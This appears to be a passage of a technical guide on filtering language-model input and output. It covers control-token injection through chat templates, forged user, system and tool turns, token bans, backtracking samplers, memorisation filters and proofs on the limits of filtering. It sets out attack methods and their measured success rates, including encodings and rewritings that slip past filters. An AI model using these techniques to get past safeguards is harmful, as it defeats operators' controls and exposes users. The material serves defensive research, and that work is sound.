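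A classifier that checks the protected model's own vectors can still miss text the model can read. If the model runs a program to decode "aGFt", the word "ham" appears only in the program's output, which comes after any check on the vectors of the original message. Many operators also rent their language model from another company and receive only its text, so they can't attach a classifier to its vectors.

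## Reserved tokens that mark turns and tool results

A chat model uses control tokens to mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. If a customer's message contains the characters that spell a control token, the tokeniser may put the real token into the prompt, and the model then treats part of the message as coming from someone else. A text filter can't detect this, because the control token and its ordinary spelling decode to the same characters.

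### From messages to one sequence

A chat service stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role. The customer is the "user", the model is the "assistant", and the operator's instructions come under "system". Many services add a "tool" role for the results of a web search or a database lookup. But a language model can only continue a sequence of tokens, so a chat template turns the list into one sequence, usually with control tokens between the messages. The guide *Chat templates* from Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models, shows that two models built from the same base model can use different control tokens. Many templates end the sequence with the tokens that start the assistant's turn. Without them, the model may continue the customer's message instead of answering it.

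Suppose the invented tokeniser from the first section gains two tokens for angle brackets (36 and 37) and three control tokens. Token 38 opens the customer's turn, 39 ends a turn and 40 opens the model's turn. If a customer types "pineapple", the template produces 38, 35, 32, 39, 40.

Templates are text files, so control tokens need a written form too. Let the written form of token 39 be the word "stop" in angle brackets. A customer now pastes in a line that contains "pineapple", this marker and "ham", with no spaces between them. The tokeniser can encode the marker in two ways:

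| Marker encoded as | Tokens in the whole prompt |
|---|---|
| control token | 38, 35, 32, 39, 8, 1, 13, 39, 40 |
| ordinary text | 38, 35, 32, 36, 19, 20, 15, 16, 37, 8, 1, 13, 39, 40 |

In the first version, the customer's turn ends after "pineapple", leaving "ham" outside it. The first token 39 came from the customer and the second from the template, but both have the same row in the lookup table, so the model cannot tell them apart. Tokenisers normally produce this version because they search for control strings before splitting the rest of the text.

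### Commands and data in one string

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) traces this kind of flaw back to early payphones, which signalled the end of a call with a 2,600-hertz tone on the same line that carried the voices. A caller could make free calls by playing that tone into the handset with a toy whistle from a cereal box.

Databases had the same problem. Suppose the recipe service builds each database query by pasting the customer's words between two quotation marks, as in `ingredient = 'ham'`. If a customer searches for "baker's yeast", the database treats the apostrophe as the closing quotation mark and tries to parse the rest as a command. That search just fails, but somebody who chose the words carefully could add a working command. Programmers call this SQL injection, after the language of the queries. A prepared statement prevents it by sending the command and the customer's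 words to the database separately, so the database never parses those words as part of the command.

*SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens* (Willison, 2024) reports the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's view that parsing control strings in input text is equivalent to SQL injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C calls the comparison dangerous. He argues that a database handles commands and data differently, while a language model only predicts the next token, so there may never be a complete fix for injected instructions.

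The two positions concern different parts of the system. A tokeniser is an ordinary program, so a developer can separate commands from data there as strictly as in a database, but there is no such separation inside the model.

### Deleting the strings or splitting them

One fix is to search each message for control strings and delete them or replace them with a placeholder. Chen and colleagues built such a filter into the program that assembles their prompts. Like any exact-match filter, it catches only the strings on its list.

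Another fix is to turn off special-token parsing, so that the tokeniser splits control strings like any other text. Hugging Face's *Tokenizer* documents a setting for this, `split_special_tokens`, which is off by default. Willison demonstrates it on Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, where the marker for the assistant's turn changes from one token, 32001, to six ordinary ones. He also expected the standard chat-template function to handle the problem by itself, but wanted confirmation.

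An audit two years later found that it usually doesn't. In *Nameless Tokenization*, Yang, Jang and Lim (2026) took the 400 most downloaded text-generation models on a public hub and excluded 120 without a chat template and 24 whose tokenisers wouldn't load without running the model's own code. They ran test conversations through the templates of the remaining 256 to see which control tokens each produced, then tried to produce the same tokens from the text of a user message. This worked with every tokeniser, and with 99.6% of them it also worked through the template function.

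They then repeated the tests with special-token parsing switched off:

| Developer | Tokenisers | Still exposed with the setting on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 59 | 84.7% |
| Nvidia | 11 | 81.8% |
| DeepSeek | 18 | 72.2% |
| IBM | 6 | 50.0% |
| AllenAI | 4 | 25.0% |
| Microsoft | 10 | 20.0% |
| Meta, Google and OpenAI | 16 | 0% |
| Others | 132 | 50.8% |
| All | 256 | 56.6% |

The setting fails so often because it splits only tokens that the developer has registered as "special". The tokeniser keeps any other added token whole, including control tokens that aren't registered as special. According to Hugging Face, special status determines which tokens a program can skip when it turns the model's output back into text. Skipping suits an end-of-turn marker, which customers don't need to see. But the software that runs tools may have to find the tool markers in the output, which probably explains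 why many developers don't register them as special. Yang and colleagues found at least one control token without special status in 56.2% of the models. The setting most often failed to split tokens that mark tool calls, tool results and the model's reasoning.

Tool results often contain text that neither the operator nor the customer wrote, such as a recipe from a stranger's website, so the tokens that mark them need at least as much protection as those that mark turns.

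*Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026), a second audit, supports this finding. It examined 400 popular chat models, which shared only 67 distinct tokeniser configurations. In 33 of these configurations, used by 255 of the models, the setting left tool or reasoning markers intact.

### An encoder that can't produce control tokens

The third repair gives the template and the messages different encoders. The French developer Mistral AI describes the idea in *Control Tokens*. Its control tokens are supposed to exist only as numbers, which the software inserts between separately encoded messages. But only that software provides the protection. When Yang and colleagues encoded prompts for Mistral's Ministral-3-8B model with standard tokenisation, text in a message could still produce control tokens.

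Their own method, nameless tokenisation, works with existing models and needs no training:

1. Copy the tokeniser and empty the table of added tokens, which it normally consults before it cuts up the text. Also remove the post-processor, the stage that, as Hugging Face's *Tokenization in Transformers v5* explains, adds markers for the start and end of a text. The copy is the content encoder.
2. Run the chat template with a placeholder where each message should go.
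3. Cut the result wherever the template wrote a control string, and replace each of those strings with its token number.
4. Put the messages back and run everything between two control tokens through the content encoder in one piece.

In the pineapple example, the template writes markers for tokens 38, 39 and 40, and step 3 turns them into those numbers. A placeholder still stands in for the message at that point, so the customer's copy of the end marker isn't there yet. Step 4 adds the message, and the content encoder can only spell out the copied marker as 36, 19, 20, 15, 16, 37. Each stretch should be encoded in one piece because a template may put ordinary text, such as a role name, directly next to a message, and encoding the two separately could split harmless text in unusual places.

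Let *C* be the set of control tokens and *E*(*t*) the set of tokens that the content encoder produces for a text *t*. The method guarantees that

*E*(*t*) ∩ *C* = ∅ for every text *t*

The two sets never overlap, whatever the customer writes, because the control tokens could be reached only through the table, and the table is empty. There is no such proof for a string filter. Its developer has to know every string that the tokeniser would convert, including any that become control strings when the tokeniser normalises them, and has to update the list when a new model adds markers.

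Yang and colleagues also tested 16,415 altered spellings of control strings, with changes in capitals, spacing and Unicode form. Standard tokenisation produced a control token for 27.3% of them. Switching off special-token parsing reduced this to 5.1% on average, but the rate for Qwen3.8-27B was 18.3%. Nameless tokenisation and the string filters produced none, so the test doesn't show that filters let more through than nameless tokenisation does. However, the proof for nameless tokenisation applies to every string, not just those tested.

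The proof assumes that only the table can produce control tokens. Zhan and colleagues, who built a similar encoder, found an exception in Kimi-K2, where five tool markers belong to the base vocabulary. For such models, their encoder searches for the shortest way to spell the text without the forbidden tokens. Such a spelling always exists because the vocabulary has a token for each of the 256 possible bytes.

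They also warn against calling the byte-pair stage directly to bypass the table, because that skips the steps that prepare the text. The output looks right for control strings, but the call drops spaces at the start of a text, loses accents written as combining marks and returns nothing for emoji.

### What the repairs do to legitimate text

Some people have good reason to send control strings. A programmer may paste in a log and ask why a conversation broke off. To measure what each repair costs them, Yang and colleagues wrote 200 test items, each with a block of text that contained the model's own control strings. The model had to copy the block, name the first marker, count the markers or replace them all with another word. These are the average shares of correct answers for five models:

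| Treatment | Copy | Name first | Count | Replace | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard tokenisation | 6.8% | 20.0% | 6.4% | 0.8% | 8.5% |
| Strings deleted | 0.0% | 8.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.2% |
| Placeholders | 0.0% | 9.2% | 32.8% | 50.0% | 23.0% |
| Lookalike characters | 0.0% | 9.2% | 39.6% | 47.6% | 24.1% |
| Nameless tokenisation | 74.0% | 81.2% | 42.8% | 41.6% | 59.9% |

Standard tokenisation does badly because a model that copies a control string produces the control token, which can end its turn. Placeholders work better than nameless tokenisation for replacing markers, presumably because the filter has already done part of the replacement.

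These items were artificial, and nobody has measured how often real customers send such text. The repair changes nothing for customers who don't send it. Yang and colleagues got the same tokens as before for every ordinary prompt they tried, and Zhan and colleagues' encoder left all 562 ordinary tool outputs in their test unchanged.

### Text that looks like a boundary

Nameless tokenisation protects the control tokens, but the characters that spell them still reach the model. To find out how much they matter, Yang and colleagues gave the five models 296 short tasks, such as judging whether a review was positive. They added the same stray instruction to each text, which asked for a harmless code, and varied only what came before it. The table shows how often the code appeared in the reply:

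| What introduced the instruction | Standard tokenisation | Strings deleted | Nameless tokenisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 62.2% | 62.4% |
| Misspelled markers | 93.0% | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| Forged user turn | 99.9% | 74.6% | 92.8% |
| Forged system turn | 46.9% | 64.5% | 68.0% |
| Forged tool result | 33.1% | 34.0% | 7.4% |

The misspelled markers produced no control tokens under any treatment, but in the forged user turn, their resemblance to a boundary raised the success rate by 30.4 points, from 62.4% to 92.8%. Real control tokens added only another 7.1 points, and they added nothing with a second, differently worded stray instruction. An operator can guarantee which tokens the model receives, but cannot similarly guarantee how the model interprets them. Deleting the strings worked better against forged user turns because it also removes text that looks like a boundary.

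The repair made the forged system turn more effective, raising its average success rate from 46.9% to 68.0%. The instruction had its own turn when the control tokens were real, but without them it became part of the customer's message, which the model was about to answer. The effect varied widely between models, with success rising from 25.7% to 90.9% on Llama-3.1-8B but falling from 100% to 71.3% on Qwen3.8-27B. Both kinds of string filter that remove the markers also raised the average success rate.

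Nearly all the improvement for forged tool results also came from one model, Qwen3.8-27B, where the forgery's success rate fell from 66.2% to 14.5%. The only other model with a tool role is Ministral-3-8B, where the forgery had never worked.

### How much the real token matters

Zhan and colleagues found a much larger effect. They placed forged turns in the results of simulated tools and measured how often a model then called the wrong tool. Splitting the markers into ordinary tokens lowered that rate by 39 to 66 percentage points in three of four model families. Splitting also lengthens the prompt, so they tested prompts that kept the control tokens but had the same number of extra tokens elsewhere. The extra length alone changed the rate by at most 1.7 points.

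Both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B. In Yang and colleagues' basic test, forged user turns succeeded against it 100.0% of the time with real control tokens and 99.7% without them. In one of Zhan and colleagues' tests, the rates were 97.8% and 39.7%. The placement of the text may explain much of this difference. User messages normally contain instructions, so text there may need little help from a control token, while tool results normally hold only data.

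Another experiment by Yang and colleagues fits this explanation. They added a sentence to the operator's instructions telling the model to treat the user message as data. On Llama-3.1-8B, the plain stray instruction then succeeded 4.1% of the time, but a forged turn with real control tokens still succeeded 98.3% of the time. Nameless tokenisation cut the forged turn's success rate to 50.0%. The warning made almost no difference to GPT-OSS-20B, which followed nearly every stray instruction with or without nameless tokenisation.

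The fourth model family in Zhan and colleagues' study shows how a model can recognize a new turn without the real token. Splitting the markers lowered Qwen3-8B's score by at most 8.1 points, but the drop grew to 49.8 points when the researchers stopped the model from writing out its reasoning before acting. They conclude that the model had been inferring from the text that a new turn was meant to begin.

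A control token gets much of its effect from training. Zhan and colleagues compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions, and each tuned version responded more strongly to the real token. During tuning, these tokens appear only at genuine boundaries, so a model can learn to treat them as reliable. It can also learn to respond similarly to other text. When the researchers simulated an attacker who adapted to their encoder, attack success returned to within 1.6 to 12.2 points of its original level.

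### Changing what the model learns

The remaining weakness comes from what the model has learned, so developers have also tried changing the training. Chen and colleagues trained models to ignore extra instructions placed in the data of each example. Hand-written attacks then succeeded less than 2% of the time, but the strongest automated attack on their Llama model still succeeded 58% of the time, down from 97%.

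Yang and colleagues tested ASIDE, a model whose developers changed how it represents instructions and data internally. None of four attacks succeeded more than 0.3% of the time, and adding nameless tokenisation brought no further improvement. But ASIDE got 74.7% of ordinary tasks right, compared with 86.1% for a version without the change. With another model trained to separate instructions from data, nameless tokenisation raised the success rate of forged system turns from 20.6% to 63.2%, so an operator should test the two defences together before relying on both.

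David C recommends limiting what a system can do if the model is fooled. One rule he cites is that a model reading somebody's text should have no more privileges than that person. While the recipe service's model is summarising recipes from strangers' websites, it shouldn't be able to change a customer's order.

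## Blocking words in what a model writes

An operator who runs the model can also block a word while the model writes its reply. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a separate program picks one token. That program can rule out certain tokens in advance or undo an earlier choice.

### Token bans

The last layer of a language model gives each token *t* a score *z*ₜ, and the program turns the scores into probabilities:

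*p*ₜ = e^(*z*ₜ) / the sum of e^(*z*) over all tokens

A token ban sets the score of every listed token to minus infinity at each generation step. This reduces the probability of those tokens to 0 and scales up the others in proportion so that they add up to 1. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) includes an early test of such a ban on GPT-2, using a list of profanity.

Suppose the invented vocabulary from the first section also has single tokens for "pineapple" and "mushrooms", and the operator bans the token "pineapple". After "Top the pizza with ham and", the probabilities might change like this:

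| Next token | Before the ban | After the ban |
|---|---|---|
| pineapple | 0.90 | 0 |
| mushrooms | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| pine | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| all others | 0.04 | 0.40 |

Banning one token sequence that spells "pineapple" leaves twenty others available. In this example, the ban makes "pine" ten times as likely, raising it from 1% to 10% of replies. If "apple" then follows "pine" eight times out of ten, the model still writes "pineapple" in 8% of replies.

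A word also has several written forms. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of instructions not to say a word, counts lower case, capitalised and upper case forms, each with and without a leading space, so "pineapple" has six forms, each with its own tokens. Many words have no token of their own. According to *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer* (2024), only 126 of 965 "bad words" are tokens in GPT-4o's vocabulary. For the other 839, an operator can ban only the pieces they are split into.

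One way to block every spelling of "pineapple" is to ban all the tokens that can begin it, which in the invented vocabulary are "p", "pi", "pin", "pine" and "pineapple". The model can then still write "apple" and "grape", but not "pepper", "soup" or "pine nuts". Banning the tokens that can cover a different letter of "pineapple" would only change which harmless words the model can't write.

Banning a sequence of tokens, such as "pine" followed by "apple", still lets the model use each token elsewhere. *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling* (2024) describes a list of this kind with 871 tokens, some of which are objectionable only next to certain others. But each banned sequence covers only one way of splitting the word into tokens.

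### A game of Taboo

In the party game Taboo, a player describes a word without using the forbidden words on a card, and the others guess the word. Candussio, Padovani and colleagues had language models play it with 194 Italian cards in *Don't Say It!* (2026). They tested Gemma 3 4B and GPT-OSS-20B, running the latter both with and without written-out reasoning. They compared several ways of keeping the forbidden words out of the descriptions.

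The simplest method was to tell the model in the prompt not to use the forbidden words. The second method banned a set of tokens before the model started writing. The set included every token that forms the beginning of a forbidden word's stem, as "pin" does for "pineapple", and every token that begins with such a stem. The third method, backtracking, banned a token only after the model had written a forbidden word. Each time the model completed a word, the program compared the word's stem with the forbidden stems. If it matched one, the program went back to the word's first token, banned that token at that position and let the model continue from there.

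A program can tell that a word has ended when the next one starts. *Decoding-Level Taboo* (2026), a different study despite the similar name, marks in advance every token that begins with the tokeniser's symbol for a new word, so the program only has to look up whether a token is marked.

The table shows the share of descriptions that followed the rules of the game:

| Model | No restriction | Instruction | Token ban | Backtracking |
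|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34.0% | 91.2% | 98.5% | 96.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, no reasoning | 24.7% | 72.2% | 82.5% | 82.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, reasoning | 34.0% | 97.4% | 92.3% | 87.1% |

The token ban let no forbidden word through with any model, and backtracking let one through in at most 1.5% of descriptions. Nearly all the remaining failures were descriptions that contained the word to be guessed, which neither method blocked. When GPT-OSS-20B ran without reasoning, 17.5% of its descriptions contained that word under both methods, compared with 3.1% under the instruction. Presumably the answer was often the most likely word left once the obvious clues were blocked.

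The ban blocked an average of 469 tokens per card, out of a vocabulary of 262,145. For one card, which included the phrase "per la miseria", it blocked 2,171 tokens because many words begin with "per" ("for") or "la" ("the"). That ban also covered "larghezza" ("width") and the English "permitting". Even so, descriptions written under the ban followed the rules slightly more often than those written with backtracking, and neither method's descriptions were consistently easier for other models to guess. Common words usually have their own tokens in a vocabulary this large, so a model can often write without the banned pieces when the list is short.

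People guessed the word correctly in 24 of 63 attempts (38.1%) when the description was written under a ban or backtracking, and in 15 of 64 (23.4%) when it was written under the instruction. Candussio and colleagues suggest that blocking pushes a model towards more precise paraphrases, but with so few guesses the difference could be chance. About 6% of the descriptions written under a ban or backtracking also drifted into another language. A recipe service that blocks "pineapple" might similarly get "ananas".

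### Tracking the characters

A program can track a forbidden word across token boundaries by checking the decoded text. It decodes each token as the model writes it and feeds the characters one at a time to a string-matching automaton, the counting machine from the section on exact strings. *LatticeBridge* (Alpay and Kilictas, 2026) uses such automata to make a model include required phrases, however the tokeniser splits them.

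Here the model writes "the ham" as the tokens "the", " h" and "am":

| Token | Character | State |
|---|---|---|
| the | t | 0 |
| the | h | 1 |
| the | e | 0 |
| " h" | space | 0 |
| " h" | h | 1 |
| am | a | 2 |
| am | m | 3 (match) |

The states would be the same if "ham" arrived as " ha" and "m". With "pineapple", a mismatch doesn't always reset the count to 0, because the word contains more than one "p". In the typo "pineapineapple", the count is 6 after "pineap". The next letter, "i", doesn't fit, but "pi" could start the word, so the count falls to 2 and the automaton still finds the match at the end.

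The program can use these states to block a token just before it completes the word. Koo, Liu and He (2024), in *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding*, combine an automaton that reads characters with a second machine that spells out each token. The combined machine lists the permitted tokens for each state, and it treats "foo" the same whether it arrives whole or as "f" and "oo". They built it to make models write valid code and data formats, but the same construction works for an automaton that accepts any text without "ham":

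| State | Text ends in | Blocked next tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | neither "h" nor "ha" | any that contain "ham" |
| 1 | "h" | those, and any that start with "am" |
| 2 | "ha" | those, and any that start with "m" |

This covers every way of splitting the word and blocks a piece only where it would complete a match, but it can act too late. If the model has already written "pineappl", the program can only block the "e", and the customer reads "pineappl" followed by something odd. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) describes a similar problem in a test where a model had to avoid the letter "e". The method can get stuck when almost all the probability lies on tokens that contain an "e".

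### Going back

Backtracking avoids this by removing the whole word:

1. Before each token, save the model's probabilities and the automaton's state.
2. Pick a token and feed its characters to the automaton.
3. If a match completes, find the token that contains its first character.
4. Delete that token and everything after it, and restore the saved state.
5. Set the deleted token's probability to 0 at that position only, and pick again.

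Suppose the model writes "Top the pizza with" and then " h" and "am". The program goes back to " h", rules it out there and picks " mushrooms". At the next position " h" is available again, so the model can still add honey. If the program had picked " ha" and then "m" instead, it would have gone back again. Only a limited number of tokens can begin the word, so the program can't return to the same position forever. Without step 5, a program that always picks the most probable token would write "ham" every time.

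*ITERGEN* (Ugare, Gumaste and colleagues, 2024) uses a milder version of step 5. It multiplies the token's probability by (1 − *γ*)^*α*, where *α* is the number of times the program has gone back over the token. With *γ* = 0.7, a value from one of the paper's experiments, going back twice leaves 9% of the original probability. *ITERGEN* also keeps the model's stored computations for the text before the deleted part, so the model doesn't have to process that text again.

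In one of their tests, nine models completed prompts designed to extract email addresses from their training data. Each model leaked between 45 and 67 addresses without backtracking and none with it. Backtracking added an average of 0.12 to 0.21 seconds to a reply, an increase of 25% to 58%.

### Why a streaming service must wait

A service that shows replies as the model writes them has to hold back any text that could be the start of a blocked word, because it can't take back characters a customer has already read. The automaton's state gives the number of characters to hold back. In state 2, the last two characters are "ha", so the service has to wait for the next one. If the word turns out to be "hat", it can release all three letters.

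The service also has to hold back any letters that come before the possible match in the same token. Suppose the blocked word is "ham" and "graham" arrives as "grah" and "am". The match starts at the fourth letter, but going back deletes all of "grah". If the service has already shown "gra", it can't go back without removing text the reader has seen.

To block "pineapple", the service has to hold back at most eight characters, or about two ordinary English tokens, so customers would hardly notice the delay. Matching only whole words adds one more character, because after "ham" the service has to check whether the word continues, as in "hamburger". Longer patterns can cause longer delays. A pattern that allows any number of separators between letters has no maximum length, so the operator would have to set one.

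### Lists of thousands

*Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) describes a sampler for removing the stock phrases of machine-written fiction. Gemma 3 12B, for example, used the name "Elara" about 85,000 times as often as people do. The sampler checks the text after every token and, if it matches a listed word, phrase or regular expression, backtracks to the start of the match. Backtracking becomes slow when the blocked strings are common.

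Paech and colleagues compared the sampler with a token ban on lists of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 patterns. To ban "catatonic", for example, the token ban blocked its first token, "cat", and with it every other word that starts with that token. GPT-5 scored the writing in 1,000 outputs for each condition. The sampler removed every listed pattern and scored slightly above the unrestricted model's 67.8 out of 100. With the token ban, the text became repetitive and incoherent. Paech and colleagues call the ban unusable at 2,000 patterns, and at 8,000 its score was 28. Both studies used Gemma 3 models, but the short lists in the Taboo study did far less damage.

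The sampler slows text generation. With 1,000 patterns, a server produced 69% less text in the same time. With 8,000 it produced 96% less, so it would take about 25 servers to do the work of one. Part of this loss occurred because the faster of the two versions generates text in chunks and checks each chunk only when it is complete. Paech and colleagues call these worst-case figures. A recipe service with two blocked words would go back much less often.

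They also trained the model to avoid these patterns, so it doesn't need to go back. A model trained to avoid 8,000 patterns used them 83% less often and scored 67.5 for writing quality. That reduction is enough for style, but a service that must never mention pineapple would still need a filter.

The same applies to the sampler's "soft ban", which multiplies a token's probability by 10^(−10*s*), where *s* is the strength of the ban. In the paper's example, a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving, and the model gives "Tapestry" a probability of 0.99. Setting *s* = 0.2 lowers this to 0.0099, but the next candidate has only 0.0005, so the sampler still picks "Tapestry". A novelist would probably welcome that exception. In the recipe service, though, the same setting would let the banned word through exactly when a customer asks for pineapple, so the operator would need *s* = 1, which works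 as a full ban.

### What a perfect tracker misses

An automaton that finds every "pineapple" still misses "p-i-n-e-a-p-p-l-e" unless the operator lets it skip separators, as the wide patterns described earlier do. Skipping separators makes it find "ham" in "with a mixer" again, but a false match often does less harm here than in a filter on customers' messages, because the program can go back to "with" and the model can write "using a mixer" instead. This doesn't work for a customer's name such as Graham, a web address or a line of code, which can't be reworded.

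Respelled words also get past the automaton. Paech and colleagues cite tests in which translation models produced banned words with small spelling changes or in related forms. Blocking may encourage this, since a misspelling such as "pinapple" can be among the most likely choices left once the correct spelling is blocked.

No list of strings can cover every paraphrase. Instead of "pineapple", the model can write "the spiky tropical fruit with a crown of leaves", which shares no useful string with the banned word. Such descriptions can work. In the Taboo study, people guessed more than a third of the words from text written under a ban or backtracking, compared with 95% when other people described the words aloud.

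### Filters against verbatim copying

Developers met the same difficulty when they tried to stop models from reproducing training data. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) introduces a filter called MemFree. Before accepting a token, the filter checks whether that token and the nine before it occur together in the training data. If they do, it sets the new token's probability to 0.

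Searching hundreds of gigabytes at every step would take too long, so MemFree uses a Bloom filter, a compact table of bits. Storing a sequence switches on several bits, at positions calculated from the sequence. To look up a new sequence, the program calculates its positions and checks whether all those bits are on. Stored sequences always pass this check. Occasionally a sequence that was never stored also passes, causing a false alarm, because other sequences switched on the same bits. For 800 gigabytes of text, the table took up 1.6 gigabytes when it held only sequences that occurred repeatedly.

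The filter blocked exact copies, but the models often wrote near copies instead. They changed punctuation or spacing, introduced spelling errors, or replaced "and" with "&". One changed token breaks every ten-token match that includes it, so a model can copy nine more tokens before the filter has to act again. Ippolito and colleagues found similar near copies from GitHub's programming assistant Copilot, whose filter blocked matches of about 150 characters. When they counted near copies as well as exact ones, they found up to twice as many memorised passages.

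A successor, BloomScrub (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025, *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement*), rewrites the text instead of blocking single tokens. It first normalises capitals, punctuation and spacing, then looks up every run of 25 characters in a Bloom filter and joins overlapping matches into longer quotations. If a quotation exceeds a set length, a language model rewrites the reply with the quotation marked for removal. BloomScrub repeats this several times and can refuse to answer if a long quotation remains.

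They tested it with models trained further on news articles. The table shows the longest overlap between any reply and the original article's continuation, in characters:

| Method | New York Times articles | CNN and Daily Mail articles |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 542 | 314 |
| MemFree | 73 | 164 |
| BloomScrub | 54 | 50 |
| BloomScrub with refusals | 41 | 42 |

Without refusals, 10.9% of replies about the first set and 5.6% about the second still contained a quotation of more than 50 characters from somewhere in the collection. Refusals reduced both figures to zero. Some long quotations contained names that should not be reworded, such as "the Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints".

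The recipe service could use the same loop to have a model rewrite any reply that mentions pineapple, and refuse if the word remains. Customers would wait longer than with backtracking, because the service would have to finish checking the text before showing it. Rewriting also doesn't settle what counts as a copy. Zhang and colleagues guarantee only that the text contains no long verbatim quotations, and they describe a similar guarantee against non-literal copying as an open problem.

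## What proofs show about the limits of filtering

The fixes described in earlier sections catch more altered words, but none catches them all. Three groups of researchers have studied whether a perfect filter is possible, and the answer depends on what the filter has to detect and how much computing power it has.

### Programs and Rice's theorem

Suppose a customer asks the recipe service for a computer program, and the operator wants to block any program that prints "ham". Searching the program's text for the word isn't enough, because a program can assemble it from single letters as it runs. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that no filter can classify every such program correctly.

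Their argument rests on Alan Turing's proof of 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. It takes only a few steps to get from there to "ham":

1. Suppose some procedure could tell, for every program, whether it ever prints "ham".
2. Take any program *Q*. Write a new program that runs *Q* with its printing switched off and then prints "ham".
3. The new program prints "ham" if *Q* stops, and prints nothing if *Q* runs forever.
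4. The procedure's answer about the new program would therefore reveal whether *Q* stops. Turing proved that no procedure can do this for every *Q*, so the procedure in step 1 can't exist.

Rice's theorem (1953) extends this to every property of a program's input and output behaviour that some programs have and others lack. It doesn't cover properties of the program's text, so a filter can still check whether a program contains the letters "ham".

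The theorem assumes unlimited time and memory, so it doesn't strictly apply to real computers, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge. An operator could also change the rule to "prints 'ham' within a million steps", which a filter can check by running the program for that many steps. Glukhov and colleagues still consider the theorem relevant because it is hard in practice to work out what a program will do, as developers of virus scanners know.

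### Rewritten replies

Glukhov and colleagues add a second argument for real systems, whose replies have a maximum length. They assume that the model can apply any reversible rewriting a customer asks for, that the customer can undo it, and that a forbidden reply stays forbidden when rewritten. The filter receives only the reply, not the customer's choice of rewriting.

If a rewriting can swap the letters of the alphabet in any way, it can turn the reply "ham" into any string of three different letters, such as "pie" or "the". There are 26 × 25 × 24 = 15,600 such strings, out of 17,576 with three letters. A filter that had to block every rewritten form of "ham" could pass only three-letter strings with a repeated letter, such as "egg". If customers can use any reversible rewriting, "egg" could also mean "ham", so the filter has to block either every three-letter string or none.

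In practice, the customer has to tell the model which rewriting to use, normally in the prompt. A filter that checks the prompt and reply together, like Anthropic's exchange classifier, may find that instruction. Glukhov and colleagues say that their second theorem doesn't cover such filters, although Rice's theorem still does. Models without a tool for running code also make mistakes with complicated rewritings, as the Base64 results showed.

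### Filters with less computing power

A filter can also fail because it has too little computing power. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, study filters that run much faster than the model they protect. They argue that a filter is worth having only if it uses less computation than the model. An operator with a filter as powerful as the model could train the filter to answer customers instead, and would also have to make sure the filter itself was safe.

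Their main result depends on three further assumptions:

- Developers can question the model while they train the filter, but the filter has no access to the model's parameters.
- Harmless prompts vary a great deal, and the filter has to let nearly all of them through.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are quick to make but take a set number of steps to solve, and using many computers at once doesn't help.

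The last assumption is plausible but unproven. The original puzzle, from 1996, relies on a calculation with large numbers that seems to require working one step at a time, but someone could still find a shortcut. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), the conference version of the paper, also assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

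If working out what a prompt asks for takes more steps than the filter can perform, but fewer than the model can, only the model can do it. Ball and colleagues prove that harmful prompts of this kind can look the same to the filter as harmless ones. The filter then has to block harmless prompts or let harmful ones through.

The theorem shows that this happens with at least one model, which the researchers designed for the proof. They concede that its behaviour may be contrived, but argue that an outside filter should work whatever model is behind it. They also point out that cryptographic weaknesses that once looked artificial have led to real thefts. That is a good reason for caution, but the proof doesn't show that any model on the market behaves this way.

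A second theorem covers filters on replies, including filters that compute for longer than the model. It applies only if the harm in a reply is very hard to detect. Ball and colleagues note that a filter on replies is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise, for example when a reply counts as harmful if it contains the word "ham".

Researchers have concluded from these proofs that filters outside the model can't guarantee safety, and that auditors need access to its internals. Guards that read the protected model's vectors have an advantage because the model has already done the intensive computation. The proofs don't rule out such guards, but they don't show that they succeed either.

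### Policies that a program can decide

In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (November 2026), Amer, Kinczel and Long examine which rules a filter on replies can enforce without mistakes. They treat a policy as a fixed set of forbidden strings. A policy is decidable if a program can always work out whether a given string belongs to the set. They assume that the model could produce any finite string and that the filter always reaches a verdict. Under these assumptions, a perfect filter exists if and only if the policy is decidable.

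A program that decides the policy can serve as a perfect filter. The proof must also show the converse, that a perfect filter can be used to build a program that decides the policy. To check whether a string is forbidden, the program tries every prompt with every possible set of random choices until the model produces that string, then sees whether the filter blocks it. The search always ends because the model can produce any string.

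If the policy is undecidable, every filter makes infinitely many mistakes. If a filter made only finitely many, a developer could add a list of corrections and make it perfect. For the same reason, a filter that misses nothing must wrongly block infinitely many permitted replies.

Here is how the result applies to some rules for replies:

| The service must never send | Decidable? |
|---|---|
| the string "ham" | yes, in one pass through the text |
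| a program that prints "ham" within a million steps | yes, by running it |
| a program that ever prints "ham" | no |
| a false statement of arithmetic, including claims about all whole numbers | no |
| any fixed set of strings, if replies have at most 2,000 characters | yes, in principle |

The last row holds because the number of possible replies is finite, so a complete list of the forbidden ones exists, though perhaps nobody could write it down. An alphabet of 26 letters and a space gives about 4 × 10²⁸ strings of 20 characters. Amer and colleagues also prove that, for an undecidable policy, no single program can produce a correct checker for every maximum length. But real services limit reply length, so the theorem doesn't rule out a perfect filter for any of them.

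### Hyphens and other encodings

A filter misses "p-i-n-e-a-p-p-l-e" for the practical reasons described earlier, such as a list that contains only the plain spelling. None of these proofs explains the miss. The wide pattern from the section on exact strings finds the word in seventeen steps, so this policy is decidable, and checking it takes far less computation than running a language model.

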